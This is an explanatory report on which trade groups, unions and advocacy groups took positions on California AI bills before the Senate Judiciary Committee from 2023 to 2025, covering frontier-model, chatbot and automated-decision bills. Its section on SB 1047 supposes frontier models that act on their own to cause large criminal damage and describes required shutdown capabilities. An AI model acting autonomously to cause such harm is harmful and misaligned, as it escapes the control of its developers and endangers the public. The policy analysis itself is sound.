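# Organizations that repeatedly testify and write letters on AI bills at the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023 to 2025

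## How positions reach the committee's record, and who appears most often

The California Senate Judiciary Committee reviews bills that would change the rules on lawsuits and liability, privacy, civil rights or free speech, and it can amend a bill, stop it or send it on. Between 2023 and 2025, it heard many of the state's main bills on artificial intelligence (AI). A fairly small set of trade associations, unions and advocacy groups repeatedly wrote to it about those bills.

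AI bills come to this committee because of the areas of law they affect. SB 243 covered companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It proposed to let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and it raised First Amendment questions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). SB 1047 proposed to let the Attorney General seek court orders and penalties over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, according to the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). AB 1018 covered automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about people in areas such as hiring and lending. It would have amended two state civil rights laws, according to the committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

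Other committees also review AI bills. SB 7, on automated decisions at work, came from the Senate's labor committee, and SB 243 was due to go to the health committee next. Bills numbered SB start in the Senate and those numbered AB start in the Assembly, the lower house, so an Assembly bill arrives only after Assembly committees and the whole Assembly have voted on it. The committee took up the five Senate bills in the table below in April and the six Assembly bills in July. Letters on the Senate bills mostly address fairly new text, but the Assembly bills had already been negotiated for months by the time the committee received letters on them.

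In 2026 a new Senate committee on privacy and digital technologies also heard AI bills. The Judiciary Committee kept some of them, including one on digital replicas, which are computer-generated likenesses of real people (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1142 (Becker)*, 2026).

### From letter to hearing

SB 243 followed the usual process. Its author, the legislator who carries the bill, was Senator Steve Padilla. Organizations sent the committee position letters, and the staff published a committee analysis before the hearing on April 8, 2025. The 14-page analysis covers existing law, the bill's provisions and the staff's comments, includes extracts from the letters, and ends with lists of the bill's four supporters and four opponents.

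Staff gave some letters much more space than others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, got three paragraphs, one for each section of the bill that it thought unconstitutional, directly after the staff's own summary of First Amendment law. Staff quoted two sentences from a coalition letter signed by the trade association TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and others. Staff's own suggestions included requiring an independent auditor and giving more guidance on what the state health department should do with the reports it would receive. Neither suggestion came from a letter they quoted.

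The initials CK appear at the top of ten of the eleven analyses behind the table and match those of Christian Kurpiewski, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) lists as deputy chief counsel. Most of this record may therefore reflect how one person quotes and lists organizations. The same agenda put SB 53, a bill on whistleblowers at frontier model companies, on the consent calendar, where members pass uncontested bills together, and scheduled SB 243 for an ordinary hearing.

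Senator Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, explained the format at the hearing of April 23, 2024, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Supporters speak first, then opponents, and each side may have two primary witnesses, who get two minutes each. After a side's primary witnesses, anyone else on that side may come to the microphone, but only to give a name, an affiliation and a position, which Umberg calls "me too" testimony. Committee members then ask questions, and the bill's author closes.

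Four primary witnesses share eight minutes, and everyone else gets about a sentence, so an organization that wants the committee to consider a detailed argument has to put it in its letter. CalChamber appeared in both roles that day on a bill about farmworkers and heat, which was unrelated to AI. Jason Schmelzer spoke as a primary witness for CalChamber and a workers' compensation coalition until Umberg asked him to wrap up. Later, Brady Van Engelen came to the microphone for CalChamber and only stated its opposition.

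### Kinds of position

The lists at the end of an analysis have only two headings, but organizations take more than two kinds of position.

A bill's sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill, or formally backs it, and works with the author to pass it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. When a bill has no outside sponsor, staff may call it "author-sponsored", as they did with SB 243. An organization listed only as a supporter wants the bill to pass but hasn't taken on a sponsor's role.

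"Support if amended" means that an organization will back a bill once the bill's author makes certain changes. The California Nurses Association took this position on AB 2930, a 2024 bill on automated decisions, and asked the author to exclude tools that employers use after hiring. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes the request but does not include the association in its support or opposition list.

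An organization that takes an "oppose unless amended" position opposes the bill as written and names the changes that would end its opposition. California Assembly staff noted in *AB 1836* that the Motion Picture Association took this position on that bill, which concerns digital replicas of dead performers, while it was still in the lower house. If a bill's author changes nothing, the film studios would remain opponents, whereas the nurses would withhold their support.

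Some organizations raise concerns in letters without taking a position on the bill. On SB 420, another bill on automated decisions, the service employees' union SEIU and the advocacy group TechEquity objected to exemptions and narrow definitions that they thought would weaken it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 420 (Padilla)* (2025) quotes both groups at length but doesn't list either as a supporter or opponent.

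### What a listing cannot show

An organization's listing as a supporter or opponent doesn't show why it took that position. The opponents of AB 2930 included two civil liberties groups, EFF and ACLU California Action, as well as Google, hospitals and insurers. Staff quoted Google at length but neither civil liberties group, so a reader cannot tell from the analysis whether those two thought the bill too strong or too weak. In its letter, Google asked the author, at a minimum, to define algorithmic discrimination by what is "unlawful" instead of what is "unjustified". The author had already made that change when the committee met. Staff acknowledged in a footnote that recent amendments had dealt with some of Google's concerns, but still listed Google as an opponent without qualification.

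It is just as hard to tell from the lists how much effort each organization made. On AB 1018, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 66 opponents, ten of them local chambers of commerce from places such as Folsom and Rocklin. Each local chamber has one line, and so does CalChamber, which led the main coalition letter. Raw counts can also be wrong because some organizations are listed twice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) lists the American Staffing Association twice among the opponents and the bill's sponsor twice among the supporters.

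The committee's record also depends on when organizations state their positions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that staff had received "no timely opposition", which does not rule out letters that arrived late or after the hearing. Positions taken earlier in the Assembly may also be missing. TechNet, CalChamber, EFF and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all opposed AB 1836 in the Assembly, where its author offered amendments that Assembly staff expected to allay many of their concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill by 11 votes to none in July 2024, as SAG-AFTRA reported. An organization's opposition in the Assembly does not prove that it still opposed the bill months later, after amendments.

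### The organizations and their positions

Four business groups appear repeatedly in the committee's record. CalChamber lobbies for employers across the state's economy. TechNet represents technology companies and their executives nationally. CCIA is a trade association for internet, software and communications firms. Chamber of Progress, also a technology industry group, describes itself as center-left.

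The unions are SEIU California, which reported more than 700,000 members in its letter on SB 420; the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the AFL-CIO; and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and other performers. TechEquity, which works on the effects of technology on jobs and housing, often writes alongside SEIU.

The remaining groups have less in common. EFF defends free expression and privacy online. Common Sense Media reviews media for families and lobbies for children's safety online. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a youth movement for AI regulation. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power. Oakland Privacy is a citizens' group that opposes surveillance, and the Greenlining Institute works for racial and economic equity.

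The table includes only positions taken before the Senate Judiciary Committee. It treats variants of a name, such as TechEquity Collaborative and TechEquity Action, as one organization. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)*, on performers' contracts, names SAG-AFTRA as sponsor and Oakland Privacy among the supporters, and records no timely opposition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes that bill as a ban on replicas of dead people without prior consent, but the table's entry for it comes from SAG-AFTRA's own account of the hearing. A dash in the AB 2602 or AB 1836 column means the organization's position is unknown.

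| Organization | AB 302 (2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | AB 2930 (2024) | AB 2602 (2024) | AB 1836 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 243 (2025) | SB 420 (2025) | SB 7 (2025) | AB 1018 (2025) | AB 1064 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | not listed | oppose | not listed | — | — | not listed | oppose | oppose | oppose | oppose | oppose |
| TechNet | not listed | oppose | not listed | — | — | not listed | oppose | oppose | oppose | oppose | oppose |
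| CCIA | not listed | oppose | not listed | — | — | not listed | oppose | oppose | not listed | oppose | oppose |
| Chamber of Progress | not listed | oppose | not listed | — | — | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | oppose | oppose |
| TechEquity | support | not listed | support | — | — | not listed | not listed | concerns | support | sponsor | not listed |
| SEIU California | not listed | not listed | not listed | — | — | not listed | not listed | concerns | support | sponsor | not listed |
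| California Federation of Labor Unions | not listed | not listed | not listed | — | — | not listed | not listed | not listed | sponsor | support | not listed |
| SAG-AFTRA | not listed | not listed | not listed | sponsor | sponsor | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| EFF | support | not listed | oppose | — | — | not listed | oppose | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
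| Common Sense Media | not listed | not listed | not listed | — | — | not listed | support | not listed | not listed | support | support |
| Economic Security California Action | not listed | sponsor | support | — | — | sponsor | not listed | not listed | not listed | support | not listed |
| Encode | not listed | sponsor | not listed | — | — | sponsor | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
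| Oakland Privacy | support | not listed | not listed | support | — | support | not listed | not listed | not listed | support | not listed |
| Greenlining Institute | sponsor | not listed | support | — | — | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | support | not listed |

CalChamber and TechNet appear most often, six times each, on the same six bills and always in opposition. CCIA joins them on five of the six and Chamber of Progress on three. TechEquity appears most often on the other side, with five entries, three of them on bills where SEIU took the same position. The business groups and this labor-led group never support the same bill. The business groups found SB 420 too onerous, while SEIU and TechEquity found it too weak.

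EFF has sided with both camps. It agreed with TechEquity on AB 302, opposed it on AB 2930, and joined TechNet and CalChamber against Common Sense Media on SB 243. Common Sense Media also backed AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots and other AI products. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists it as a supporter and identifies no sponsor. Economic Security California Action and Oakland Privacy are the only supporters in the table that took part in both the frontier model bills and the automated decision bills.

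These counts depend on the choice of bills. Five of the eleven concern automated decisions (AB 302, AB 2930, SB 420, SB 7 and AB 1018), which raises TechEquity's total, and only two concern digital replicas, SAG-AFTRA's main subject here. CalChamber and TechNet opposed AB 1018 but are not listed as opponents of AB 2930, a similar bill. Amendments that AB 2930's author had just made for business may have satisfied them, or their letters may have arrived too late to be listed.

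There is very little evidence for 2023. That year's main bill on algorithmic discrimination, AB 331, would have required impact assessments of automated decision tools and notice to the people they affect. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision, and it never reached the Senate. The remaining 2023 bill, AB 302, asked the state's technology department to inventory the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The Assembly had passed it 79 to 0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) records no known opposition. The business groups first appear in the table with SB 1047, in April 2024.

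## Trade associations and AI safety groups on rules for frontier models

In April 2024 CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 1047 at the committee, while three advocacy groups backed it as sponsors. The governor vetoed the bill that September. The dispute resumed in 2025 over SB 53, a narrower bill that became law. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried both bills.

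### The two sides

The committee received only two letters against SB 1047, though Senator Umberg said at the hearing that he had also had "a bazillion phone calls" (CalMatters transcript). Chamber of Progress sent one letter. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber signed the other on behalf of eight associations, including TechNet and CCIA (CCIA, 2024). Daylami had previously been chief consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, according to CalChamber.

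Neither letter lists the companies that belong to the associations or fund them. Wiener told the committee that Chamber of Progress's members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber. The best clue about the other associations is in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a notice they sent to legislators in August 2024, which states that many of their members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety. The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The associations therefore probably spoke for some of the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated, but the notice doesn't name the members that had signed, and other companies signed after the first seven.

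Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, one of the three sponsors, as a teenager in San Jose in 2020, and was 19 when she testified. The second sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. The third, Economic Security California Action, wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor in 2025, when the other two groups backed SB 53.

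The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed nine opponents of SB 1047, all trade or business associations. Eight had signed the coalition letter, and the ninth was Chamber of Progress. The committee listed 41 supporters, including the sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research, or small technology firms and investors, such as Elicit and Lionheart Ventures. The list of supporters includes only one labor organization, a district council of iron workers, although staff wrote in their summary that "labor organizations" supported the bill. SAG-AFTRA, SEIU California and the state labor federation are not on the list, so any support they gave SB 1047 probably came later.

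### What SB 1047 required in April 2024

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or basic arithmetic steps, and any model likely to perform as well as one that size. Wiener said the largest existing models had used about 10^25. Encode Justice expected a covered model to cost at least $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability", even after later modification. The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that would make any of these harms much easier to cause:

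- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could make the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

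A new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department would have received the certifications. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which even Chamber of Progress praised.

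### Conflicting federal and state rules

CCIA and its partners argued that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained models that posed a serious national risk, and to share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidelines for testing. SB 1047 introduced its own concepts, such as "hazardous capability", so developers would have had to satisfy two sets of standards. The coalition expected this to add cost and confusion without a matching gain in safety, and wanted California to wait until the U.S. AI Safety Institute had finished its work. SIIA (2024), one of the eight associations, published a May 2024 letter that repeated the point to the Senate's appropriations committee.

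Wiener replied by asking how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy. He said lobbyists had told him in 2018 to leave net neutrality to Congress, and six years later Congress still hadn't acted. If Congress did act on AI, it could override California's law. He also warned that the executive order's future was in doubt. Committee staff noted that SB 1047 used the same computing threshold as the order, which suggests less conflict than the coalition feared.

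Senator Dave Min doubted that California could pay for regulators with enough expertise, and he thought companies might later cite a weak state law as a reason to avoid a federal one. He said he would still vote for the bill.

In August 2024 CalChamber said that "the federal government IS acting", citing new draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. This removed the main federal requirement that the coalition had asked California to defer to, and Wiener's doubts about the order proved correct.

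The complaint about inconsistent state laws has become a national dispute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of four leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

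Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November 2026 midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow once Democrats control both chambers in January. For now, companies face the varied state laws the coalition warned about, without the national standard it wanted.

### Speculative harm and misuse by others

Chamber of Progress (2024) questioned whether the dangers were real, writing that SB 1047 forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" and other scenarios with "no basis in reality". It also objected that developers had to assess hazards before training, when nobody could know what a model would be able to do, and had to allow for changes that outsiders might make to it later. It argued that no developer could rule out all of these hazards, so work on covered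 models would stop.

Staff disputed the claim about reality, writing that it stood in "direct contrast to the very clear public proclamations from industry leaders". Their main evidence was a 2023 statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who also endorsed SB 1047. The signatures show that people who build frontier models took the danger seriously, but not how likely it was. Wiener himself wrote that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, only "warning signs" that much larger ones might.

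The opponents also disagreed among themselves. The coalition wrote of the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". Jess Meyers, testifying for Chamber of Progress, said the bill raised "legitimate concerns". Meyers also told the senators that people will hack whatever developers build, which makes it harder to dismiss misuse as imaginary.

The coalition called the timing problem a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not train it without first declaring it safe. Staff answered that this misread the bill, which only required a developer to decide whether it could declare the model safe. A developer that couldn't could still train the model under safeguards, and staff expected most developers to do this. Staff were right about the declaration, but another clause barred training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained,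 so some developers might still have had to stop. Staff also accepted that parts of the bill were arguably too vague, and Wiener promised to keep working on them.

The supporters had a weaker answer on misuse by third parties. The coalition thought that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, and that developers who release their models openly cannot monitor or shut down every copy. The bill limited the duty to reasonable safeguards against a few very large harms, far short of the "every conceivable harm" in Chamber of Progress's letter. But Umberg feared that a company with 1 percent of the blame might have to pay all the damages if the main culprit was overseas. Wiener agreed to work with him on limits.

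By August, CalChamber was comparing the bill to a law that made engine designers automatically liable for any dangerous car built around their engine. The comparison is overstated, since CalChamber acknowledged in the same notice that the amended bill required "reasonable care".

### Favored incumbents

Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. It said that SB 1047 gave special treatment to existing models and to "derivative" models built on them, so newcomers would find it easier to build on an incumbent's model than to train a rival. Meyers added that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold that only the largest companies could reach in 2024 might cover startups within two years.

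Wiener wrote in reply that the bill covered only a few developers, whose models cost more than $100 million each, and that most startups would have no new duties. Economic Security California Action argued that the bill would help small firms because it required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and treat customers fairly.

At the hearing, Wiener pointed out that Chamber of Progress represented the companies it said the bill would favor. Companies rarely lobby against their own advantage, so this is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it doesn't address the concern about cheaper computing. Umberg called that concern legitimate and asked Meyers for proposed wording. Wiener refused to promise amendments based on a premise he rejected. Even so, the final bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded cheaper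 models however fast computing power grew.

### From the hearing to the veto

The committee passed SB 1047 by 8 to 0, with the roll still open for absent members. Senator Roger Niello said he could not yet support the bill but respected the effort too much to oppose it. The full Senate passed it by 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

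Opposition grew over the summer. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't expected such a large counterattack. Wiener made some changes the coalition had sought. CalChamber acknowledged in August that amendments had addressed two complaints from the March letter, the penalty of perjury and the timing of training, but maintained that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

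Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The coalition's March letter had also criticized the bill for "equating model size to risk". The letter may not have persuaded Newsom, since many others opposed the bill by then. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he appointed a group of experts to propose a new approach.

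### SB 53 and the associations' return

Wiener began again with the least disputed parts of SB 1047. When the committee took up SB 53 in April 2025, the bill covered only CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The sponsors argued that confidentiality agreements could keep employees from reporting dangers, and that existing law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while dangerous work on AI might be legal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) recorded no opposition and reported that the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee, which took up the bill first, had voted 13 to 0 for it.

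The associations took positions on the bill again after Wiener added safety duties that drew on the report by Newsom's experts. By July 2025 the bill required large developers to publish a safety protocol, report on the risks of each new model and notify the state of serious incidents within 15 days. Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CalChamber and other technology associations took an "oppose unless amended" position, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee then made the bill stricter, in part by requiring annual outside audits from 2030.

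Most of the later changes went the other way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed them in its September analysis as steps "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

| Provision | After the July hearing | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that triggers the fullest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
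| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the technology department |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside a company | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The associations were not solely responsible for these changes. Adam Billen of Encode told the Assembly committee that the last round of changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

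CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the amendments but kept their position. They still wanted 60 days to correct violations, stronger protection for trade secrets, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also thought existing whistleblower law was enough.

The three opponents first complained that the bill was too lenient on smaller developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful and potentially risky model. Staff had counted the higher revenue threshold as a concession to opponents, but these three objected to it. CalChamber's position was consistent, since it had also criticized SB 1047 for ignoring dangerous small models. Chamber of Progress had argued in 2024 that regulation would crush newcomers, but its lobbyist now endorsed the other associations'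 comments.

SB 53 also partly addressed the old complaint about conflicting rules by letting the state's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal standard that was at least as strict.

Anthropic, which would have to follow SB 53, supported the final bill. It wrote that it preferred a federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said that it and other leading developers already did much of what the bill required, and that a legal duty would stop them from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. By then SEIU California, the state labor federation and Common Sense Media also supported SB 53. The Assembly committee passed the bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it later that month.

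## Labor unions and employers on automated decisions

Employers use software to rank job applicants, set quotas and flag workers for dismissal. Banks and hospitals use similar systems to make decisions about customers and patients. In 2024 and 2025 the committee took up four major bills on these automated decision systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan carried AB 2930 and then AB 1018, which covered decisions in many areas, and Senator Padilla's SB 420 had a similar scope. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 dealt only with work.

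### The sponsors

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, and SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018. SEIU told the committee that many of its members, who work in the public and private sectors, use automated systems to do their work faster. The union wanted rules for the technology and did not ask for a ban.

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed 57 supporters of AB 1018, including firefighters, tenants' advocates and consumer groups. Part of the sponsors' letter repeats almost word for word a letter that Consumer Reports, the Greenlining Institute and others sent about AB 2930 a year earlier. TechEquity supported both bills, so it may have drafted the shared text.

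### The case for testing, notice and human review

The unions first argue that these systems are already common. In its letter on SB 7, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the labor federation cited a 2024 national survey in which 40 percent of workers reported some form of automated task management. The share was 63 percent among Black workers, 52 percent among Latino workers and 35 percent among White workers. These figures don't show whether automated management harms workers. As examples of harm, the federation said that Amazon uses algorithms to push warehouse workers to work faster and often fires them automatically, and that Teramind's software can flag a worker as a likely thief based on debts or spending habits.

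The next step in the argument is that the systems can be biased or wrong. SEIU and TechEquity cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as White applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. In their analyses of all four bills, committee staff also described a hiring tool at Amazon. The company's engineers began building it in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 they had found that it favored men for technical jobs, because it had learned from ten years of mostly male resumes. Staff called this a "deployment", but the Reuters article they quoted called the tool "experimental". The case is good evidence of how a system becomes biased, but weaker evidence that women were denied jobs because of the tool.

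The unions argue that people cannot contest a decision if they don't know how it was made. Bauer-Kahan wrote that consumers currently cannot see what part these systems play in a decision. The staff analysis of SB 7 gives the example of Mr. Diallo, a contractor in Los Angeles whose entry pass stopped working. Automatic emails then ordered colleagues to disable his accounts and escort him out, and neither his manager nor the director could stop the process. His employer took three weeks to discover that a manager who had been laid off had never renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system.

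The case shows why someone needs the power to override an automated decision. But a person made the original mistake, and the software seems only to have followed fixed rules. SB 7 might not have helped him, because it covered systems "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produce a score, classification or recommendation.

From these premises the sponsors concluded that the law should require testing, notice, human review and a right to appeal. The two bills divided up the work:

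- **AB 1018** required developers to test their systems for accuracy and bias and to have an independent auditor check their compliance. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, had to notify people before and after a decision and let them opt out, correct their data and appeal.
- **SB 7** required employers to give workers 30 days' notice of a new system. An employer could not rely primarily on software to hire, promote, discipline or fire. A human reviewer had to investigate and find supporting evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work.

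SB 7 also included a private right of action, which lets injured individuals sue. AB 1018 left enforcement to public agencies, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

The sponsors' lending and health care examples support testing more than notice and appeal, because a rejected borrower who gets a notice about one application cannot detect a pattern across thousands. Notice and appeal are more useful against errors in a single person's case.

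### Existing law and broad definitions

Employers' first response was that discrimination is already illegal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Google wrote about AB 2930 that anything unlawful without AI is also unlawful with it. Google feared a "two-tiered standard", with one rule for human decisions and another for software, and suggested amending existing civil rights laws to state that they apply to AI. The coalition led by CalChamber made a similar argument about SB 7, saying that workers who suffer discrimination can already sue under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

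A right to sue does little for people who can't tell that a system has treated them unfairly. Staff quoted *Help Wanted*, a 2018 report by Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke, which found that jobseekers could see little of the tools assessing them and that regulators lacked the resources to oversee those tools. Google's letter accepted that the law could punish companies for failing to meet assessment and transparency requirements.

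Financial firms pointed out that federal law already requires lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected and to give them a way to dispute inaccurate information. They added that an appeal under AB 1018 would mean assessing mortgages by hand, which the industry had not regularly done for nearly three decades.

Opponents also complained that the bills covered too much. The Consumer Technology Association objected that AB 2930 required an assessment of "any" tool used for the decisions it covered, however small the risk. AB 1018 listed 16 areas of decision-making, from jobs and housing to private arbitration and elections.

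CalChamber's coalition gave an example involving SB 7's ban on systems that obtain or infer a worker's political beliefs. Someone applying to work for the California Democratic Party might list a job with a Democratic senator on their resume. Any software that read the resume would pick up the applicant's politics, which are relevant to the party job anyway. Staff conceded that the bill's separate ban on predicting workers' behavior or characteristics was so broad that it probably covered many systems already in use.

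### One hundred applicants for one job

The coalition's most detailed objection to SB 7 concerned hiring. It imagined a medium-sized company with one or two human resources staff that receives 100 resumes for one position. On the coalition's reading, the company would have to:

1. send 100 notices saying that it uses an automated system
2. fill the job, then send 99 more notices to the people it rejected
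3. give each of them 30 days to appeal
4. answer every appeal within 14 business days, using a reviewer who took no part in the hiring and may not have seen the other resumes
5. if an appeal succeeds, put the decision right, even though someone else now has the job

The 199 notices would have taken less work than the coalition suggested, because SB 7 let employers send them by email or hyperlink and most of the required content would have been the same for everyone. Appeals were a bigger problem. Even ten appeals would have required ten fresh reviews in about three weeks, each by someone who might have no basis for comparing candidates. The bill required an employer to "rectify" a wrong decision within 21 business days but didn't explain how to do that when the job had gone to someone else. The coalition pointed out that the employer might have to withdraw an offer or fire the new hire.

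The American Staffing Association said staffing agencies cannot notify people before using software to search job boards and the internet for candidates, because they don't yet know whom the search will find. After a search, they might have to send thousands of notices a day to people who were never suitable. The association proposed a general notice on agencies' websites instead and said New York City already allowed this.

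None of these objections applies to firing. A worker facing dismissal is one identifiable person, and a successful appeal does not necessarily take a job from anyone else. McNerney's amendments followed this distinction by removing job applicants from the bill's definition of "worker", which ended their right to appeal. Employers still had to tell applicants about the software, though an automatic reply was enough.

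### The dispute over audits

AB 1018 required independent audits of developers, and of deployers whose systems affected more than 6,000 people in three years. CalChamber's coalition wanted companies to assess themselves instead. It argued that there were so few auditors that they could charge inflated fees, which companies would pass on to customers. It also argued that auditors would see trade secrets without being subject to any professional standards.

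Staff thought audits would stop companies from cutting corners to compete and make up for state agencies' limited expertise. They quoted a 2024 federal report that called independent audits "central to any accountability structure". The same report acknowledged that standards for auditors still needed much work, which partly supports the coalition. But a lack of standards is a better reason to delay audits than to abandon them. The shortage of auditors may also be temporary, since the coalition predicted that the requirement would create "a costly cottage industry tomorrow".

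### Which objections became amendments

The committee's analyses of the two bills report these changes, all of which the bills' authors had accepted:

| Bill | Objection | What the author agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1018 | Opting out is unworkable | Remove the right to opt out |
| AB 1018 | Notices before each decision are unworkable | Require only a general notice beforehand |
| AB 1018 | Outside audits are costly and auditors scarce | Drop audits of deployers and delay audits of developers until 2030 |
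| AB 1018 | Too many public bodies can enforce the bill | Narrow the list of local prosecutors |
| AB 1018 | Federal law already covers financial firms | Exempt those that develop and use their own systems from one section |
| SB 7 | Notices and appeals cannot work in hiring | Remove hiring from most duties |
| SB 7 | Resumes reveal personal traits | Lift the ban on obtaining such information |

CalChamber's coalition stayed opposed to AB 1018. It had asked Bauer-Kahan to delete all notice rights, appeal rights and outside audits, but she had kept reduced versions of each.

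Staff introduced most of these changes with the words "in response to", which ties them more closely to the letters than timing alone would, but doesn't show that any one letter caused a change. AB 1018's other opponents included the University of California and Kaiser Permanente, and many of them would have used the systems it regulated. On SB 7, staff attributed the change on hiring to the concerns of the staffing association and CalChamber "and other concerns". Staff didn't always welcome the changes opponents won, and noted that Bauer-Kahan had dropped audits of deployers "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight".

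### When the sides shifted

Staff didn't report why EFF and ACLU California Action joined Google and the California Bankers Association in opposing AB 2930. Businesses could object to the annual assessments it required for most systems, while civil liberties groups could object that it gave companies 45 days to fix a violation before prosecutors could seek a court order.

Staff reported that recent amendments had persuaded several advocacy groups that had asked for changes to AB 2930 to support it outright. The amendments also changed "unjustified" discrimination to "unlawful" discrimination, as businesses had wanted, but Google and the banks remained opposed.

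SB 420 drew criticism from both labor and business. TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA argued that it would make automated systems so "onerous and risky" that businesses would go back to human decisions, which have their own history of bias. It is fair to compare the software with human decision-makers, but the argument assumes that the software discriminates less than the people it replaces, which needs to be tested.

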